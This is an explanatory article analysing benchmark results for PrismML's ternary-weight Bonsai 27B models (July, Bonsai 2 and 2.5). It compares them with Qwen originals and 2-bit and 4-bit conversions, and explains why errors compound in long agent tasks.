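The July model averages 80.5 across 15 benchmarks, against 85.1 for its 16-bit original. PrismML ran these tests in thinking mode, which it had probably switched off for the April models. The benchmarks include all six from April. On those six, the 27B model keeps a calculated 96.3% of its original's average, and the 8B model keeps 95.2%.

The difference is much larger in long reasoning. On the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests, the ternary 27B model scores 90.8 and 87.5, and the original scores 93.3 on both. In the Microsoft tests, Ternary Bonsai 8B kept only a third of its original's AIME score. Those tests used the 2024 and 2025 problems and different settings, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap. The extra size may not fully explain it either, since PrismML could have trained the 27B model on more examples of long reasoning, which seem to have helped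 ThinkBit a great deal.

The July model's largest losses are on MMMU-Pro (79.9 to 69.0), IFBench (68.0 to 58.5) and τ²-bench (82.9 to 73.6). MMMU-Pro consists of questions about images. In τ²-bench, the model acts as a customer service agent, talking to a simulated customer and using software tools to solve their problem.

This time PrismML also tested compressed rivals. A 4-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B scored almost as high as the original but takes up 17.6 GB. The 9.4 GB "2-bit" version averaged 72.7, nearly eight points below Bonsai. It was slightly ahead of Bonsai on MMLU-Redux, with 88.9 against 88.1, but scored 57.5 on the 2026 AIME and 56.4 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, where Bonsai scored 82.8. PrismML points out that casual testing would miss this kind of damage. However, PrismML did not include a smaller 4-bit model, the kind of rival that beat Ternary Bonsai 8B in the Microsoft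 tests.

The larger model needs more memory and time. At 7.2 GB, it does not fit in the 6 GB available on an iPhone, so PrismML offers a 1-bit version for phones, with a theoretical size of 3.9 GB and an average score of 76.1. On an M4 Pro with llama.cpp, the ternary model generates 18 tokens a second, compared with 76 for the 8B model, and processes 125 prompt tokens a second, compared with 455. The thinking-mode scores depend on reasoning before the answer, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning take more than nine minutes at 18 tokens a second.

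The 27B model needs less memory for long texts than its size suggests, because only 16 of its 64 blocks have a KV cache that grows with the text. PrismML measured peak memory of 8.7 GB with 10,000 tokens of text and 14.7 GB with 100,000, an increase of about 67 KB per token. The 8B model's cache needs 147 KB per token. This improvement comes from Alibaba's design for Qwen3.6, not from ternary weights.

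PrismML also changed its intelligence density formula, replacing the natural logarithm with a base-2 logarithm, which makes every density 44% higher. The July page gives Ternary Bonsai 27B a density of 0.40. The April formula would give it 0.28, compared with 0.80 for the 8B model at its theoretical size.

The July announcement and download page differ on how well the model handles long tasks. In the announcement, PrismML describes agents that "stay coherent across many steps". On the download page, it says agentic coding, in which a model edits several files, runs tests and repairs its mistakes, is "not yet a strong target".

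### The average for Bonsai 2

Two months later, PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* called the new model practically lossless. The model averages 83.9 on 20 benchmarks, compared with 85.4 for Qwen3.8 27B and 83.6 for the 16-bit version of the older Qwen3.6 27B.

| Type of test | Number of benchmarks | Qwen3.8 27B | Ternary Bonsai 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and tool calling | 2 | 79.7 | 77.6 |
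| Coding | 4 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| Following instructions | 2 | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 3 | 86.7 | 84.0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 97.1 | 96.6 |
| Images | 5 | 81.6 | 78.6 |

The four coding benchmarks involve writing functions or short programs, and none requires dozens of steps of work on an existing project. PrismML nevertheless listed better "long-horizon agentic performance" among the improvements, and wrote that the model preserved much of the original's ability in coding agents and long tasks.

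On the day of the release, a Hacker News commenter objected that the benchmarks left out long agent runs, where rounding errors would probably add up. Cornelißen (2026) reports this objection alongside PrismML's figures in *Bonsai 2 27B*, a German article about the release.

PrismML's own later tests proved the commenter right. The scores below come from PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, published in November.

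| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Qwen3.8 27B | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source Python projects | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Complete harder software engineering tasks | 30.1 | 0 | 27.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks by typing commands | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| AppWorld | Do everyday jobs across several simulated apps | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
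| τ³-bench | Serve simulated customers, using tools | 72.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| BigCodeBench | Write short programs that use software libraries | 61.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve programming-contest problems | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

In September, Bonsai 2 kept 98.2% of the original model's average score, but it kept only 75% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on AppWorld, and it solved no DeepSWE tasks. The 20 benchmarks in the September average mostly covered tasks that take a single answer. Adding the first five benchmarks in this table would have lowered the retention to about 93%.

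That calculation is approximate because PrismML changed its test settings between the two releases. Qwen3.8 27B averaged 79.7 on τ²-bench and BFCL v3 in September, but 75.9 on benchmarks with the same names in November. In the November results, Bonsai 2 was also about four points behind the original on both BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, whereas in September it was 0.6 points behind on average across four coding tests that included those two.

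### Why errors add up in agents

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and requests an action, such as opening a file. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model reads in full before requesting the next action. A coding task can take dozens of these rounds.

A small loss at each step adds up, as it does in long reasoning. Suppose a SWE-bench task takes 50 calls, and compression adds a 0.56% chance of a fatal mistake to each call. The chance of avoiding such a mistake in all 50 calls is 0.9944^50, or about 76%. That alone would reduce the original model's score of 80.6 to about 61, close to what Bonsai 2 scored.

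Mistakes also affect the calls that follow. If the model edits the wrong function, the project contains a new bug. If it misreads an error message, its mistaken explanation stays in the text and may mislead it again. It can also repeat the same failed action until it reaches a limit on steps or tokens.

Agents have an advantage over a model solving a mathematics problem, because failed tests and error messages can reveal their mistakes. If the model in this example detected and repaired half of its fatal mistakes, its score would be about 70 instead of 61, so the ability to recover can matter as much as the number of mistakes.

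Bonsai 2's zero on DeepSWE more likely came from a systematic problem, such as getting stuck in loops, than from small, independent mistakes. At the same error rate per call, tasks would need more than 700 calls for such mistakes to lower the score from 30.1 to below 0.5. PrismML does not explain the zero, but it acknowledges that the model tended towards "excessive thinking and repetitive loops".

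### What changed in version 2.5

Bonsai 2.5 has the same original model, number of weights and weight format as Bonsai 2, but its training is different. PrismML says the training aims to help the model interpret the results of tool calls, change course when a step fails, and keep to the original goal throughout a task. The announcement does not describe the training data or method.

The new training recovered about three-quarters of the points that Bonsai 2 had lost on SWE-bench Verified, about 94% on AppWorld and just under 90% on DeepSWE. It recovered only 41% on Terminal-Bench, where the model is still more than ten points behind the original. The LiveCodeBench score fell by 0.8 points, which may be due to chance.

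These gains also show that three-valued weights were not the main obstacle. If the format could not support long tasks, training in the same format would not have helped so much.

However, some of the gain may be new ability rather than recovered ability. Bonsai 2.5 scores higher than the 16-bit original on τ³-bench, which suggests that it learned something about tool use that the original had not. Qwen3.8 27B might also improve with the same training. PrismML's comparison is therefore a fair guide to which finished model works better, but it probably understates how much ternary weights reduce performance.

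PrismML also compared both versions with ordinary conversions of Qwen3.8 27B. Local Model Watch's *「Ternary-Bonsai-2.5-27B-GGUF」27Bの3値化テキスト生成モデル* (2026), a Japanese guide to the model, reproduces the results. The tool-calling average covers five benchmarks, and the coding average covers SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench.

| Version | Size | Tool-calling average | Agentic coding average |
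|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, 16-bit | 53.8 GB | 77.7 | 60.5 |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | 10.1 GB | 75.3 | 55.5 |
| GSQ-RCO IQ2_S | 9.3 GB | 74.1 | 52.5 |
| Unsloth UD-IQ2_XS | 7.6 GB | 75.3 | 47.8 |
| Ternary Bonsai 2 27B | 5.93 GB | 67.0 | 37.9 |
| Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B | 5.93 GB | 77.2 | 54.2 |

Bonsai 2 had the lowest averages of all. The 7.6 GB Unsloth file scored 89.6 on AppWorld and 17.7 on DeepSWE, compared with 51.2 and zero for Bonsai 2. Low precision alone therefore does not make long tasks impossible. An ordinary 2-bit file was a better choice than Bonsai 2 for an agent if there was room for another 1.7 GB.

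Version 2.5 reverses this result, beating the Unsloth file by 1.9 points on tool calling and 6.4 on agentic coding. Its coding average is within 1.3 points of that of a file 70% larger. The version 2.5 file that runs in the official llama.cpp has no size advantage, because at 7.67 GB it is about as large as the Unsloth file.

### Tests by other people

In *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090*, Bartlett (2026) compared Bonsai 2 with a 4-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a 24 GB graphics card. Bonsai 2 generated 77.6 tokens a second and the 4-bit model 42.1, but they took almost the same time to process a prompt. With the 8,000 tokens of context used in the test, Bonsai 2's memory use peaked at 8.5 GB, compared with 18.5 GB for the 4-bit model, so it fits on a 12 GB card but not on an 8 GB one.

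Bartlett also gave both models 47 messages to sort for an AI agent. For each message, the model had to choose a tool, a mode and a scope (the earlier information the message referred to). The 4-bit model got all three right for 19 messages and Bonsai for 12.

| Choice | 4-bit Qwen3.8 27B | Ternary Bonsai 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 28 | 28 |
| Mode | 24 | 27 |
| Scope | 28 | 18 |
| All three | 19 | 12 |

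Bonsai lost its points by choosing stored facts as the scope on 23 messages where the right answer was the current session or everything. A difference of seven messages out of 47 could be due to chance, but so many errors in the same direction suggest a real weakness. Bartlett switched thinking off, while PrismML's 98.2% is for thinking mode, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Early users of Bonsai 2 also noticed that it spends a long time reasoning. The developer Simon Willison waited 18 minutes for a drawing in SVG, a format that describes images in text. The same prompt took another user over 38 minutes on an older Mac at 14.2 tokens a second, or roughly 32,000 tokens. A third user saw PrismML's browser demo get stuck in a loop while reasoning incorrectly.

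There are fewer tests of version 2.5. The most useful one in *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop* (Cornelißen, 2026) comes from a Hacker News user who ran Bonsai 2 and 2.5 on eight long agent tasks. Each solved five, but version 2.5 took 17% fewer steps and 29% less time. This supports PrismML's claim that version 2.5 works more efficiently, but neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that it solves more tasks. Based on their SWE-bench scores, Bonsai 2 should solve about five of the eight and version 2.5 about six, so a tie could easily be chance.

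Other users' experiences were mixed. One ran the model on a Mac mini with 24 GB of memory, where it built a Tetris clone on its own at 7 to 8 tokens a second. Another asked for a simple loan calculator on a MacBook Pro with an M2 chip, and the model reached its output limit without producing anything usable.

### Size, original model and training

Bonsai 2 and 2.5 differ only in training, so they give the cleanest comparison PrismML has published. Each earlier step changed several things at once.

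Between July and September, the size stayed the same but the original model changed from Qwen3.6 to Qwen3.8. Eight benchmarks in mathematics, instruction following and tool calling appear in both releases. On these, the average score rose by 1.5 points for the originals and 5.2 points for the ternary models, so the share of the original's score that the ternary model kept rose from 95% to over 99%. Most of the ternary models' improvement therefore came from losing less in the conversion. PrismML may have improved its method, or Qwen3.8 may be easier to compress. PrismML's list of changes includes the new original but no new method.

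Even this comparison is rough, because PrismML's average for the 16-bit Qwen3.6 27B on the two instruction-following tests was 78.5 in July and 74.5 in September.

The effect of size is harder to isolate. The table uses the six benchmarks on which PrismML published results for both the April models and the July 27B model. The last three columns are calculated, and the final one corrects for guessing.

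| Ternary Bonsai model | Average, original | Average, ternary | Retention | Increase in mistakes | MMLU-Redux score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 66.6 | 58.5 | 88% | 24% | 67% |
| 4B | 77.1 | 70.7 | 92% | 28% | 82% |
| 8B | 79.3 | 75.5 | 95% | 18% | 82% |
| 27B (July) | 87.1 | 83.9 | 96% | 25% | 92% |

Retention rises with size, partly because the larger originals make fewer mistakes. Ternary conversion adds 18 to 28% more mistakes at every size, with no clear trend. The exception is knowledge, where the 27B model keeps much more of its original's MMLU-Redux score than the smaller models do. This fits the idea that a larger network has more room to store facts in coarse weights. But the 27B model also had a newer original and benefited from thinking mode, so size may not explain the whole difference.

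Studies that apply one method to several sizes of the same model family are better evidence. With Wang and colleagues' CAT-Q, Qwen3 32B lost about half as many points as the 8B model, although the 235B mixture-of-experts model lost as much as the small ones. With Sukthanker and Cameron's ThinkBit, scores on MATH-500 fell by 18 points at 1.7B and 5 at 8B. Apart from mixture-of-experts models, larger models seem to tolerate very low precision better.

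That helps PrismML's rivals as well. Unsloth's 2.6 GB version of Qwen3 8B, at about 2.5 bits per weight, scored 1.0 on AIME in the Microsoft tests. Its version of Qwen3.8 27B uses only 2.27 bits per weight, yet scores 71.8 on SWE-bench Verified. The original models and the tests differ, but ordinary 2-bit conversion works much better on the newer 27B model. PrismML's method may therefore have a smaller advantage at 27B than at 8B.

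Comparing Bonsai with other developers' ternary models, such as DeepGrove's Maple and BitCPM-CANN from the Chinese group OpenBMB, cannot isolate the effect of size either, because the training data and architecture also differ.

Testing PrismML's three newer small models side by side would give a clearer picture of how size affects the loss, because they all come from the same generation of Qwen. PrismML (2026) added these 2B, 4B and 9B ternary models, made from Qwen3.5, to the Bonsai 2 family on 15 October 2026. Including the family's 27B model in the comparison would mix generations again, since it comes from Qwen3.8. The new models accept images as well as text and handle up to 262,000 tokens, and the smallest takes up 0.43 GB. PrismML's documentation describes the Bonsai 2 family as the successor to all the first-generation models, including the three from April.
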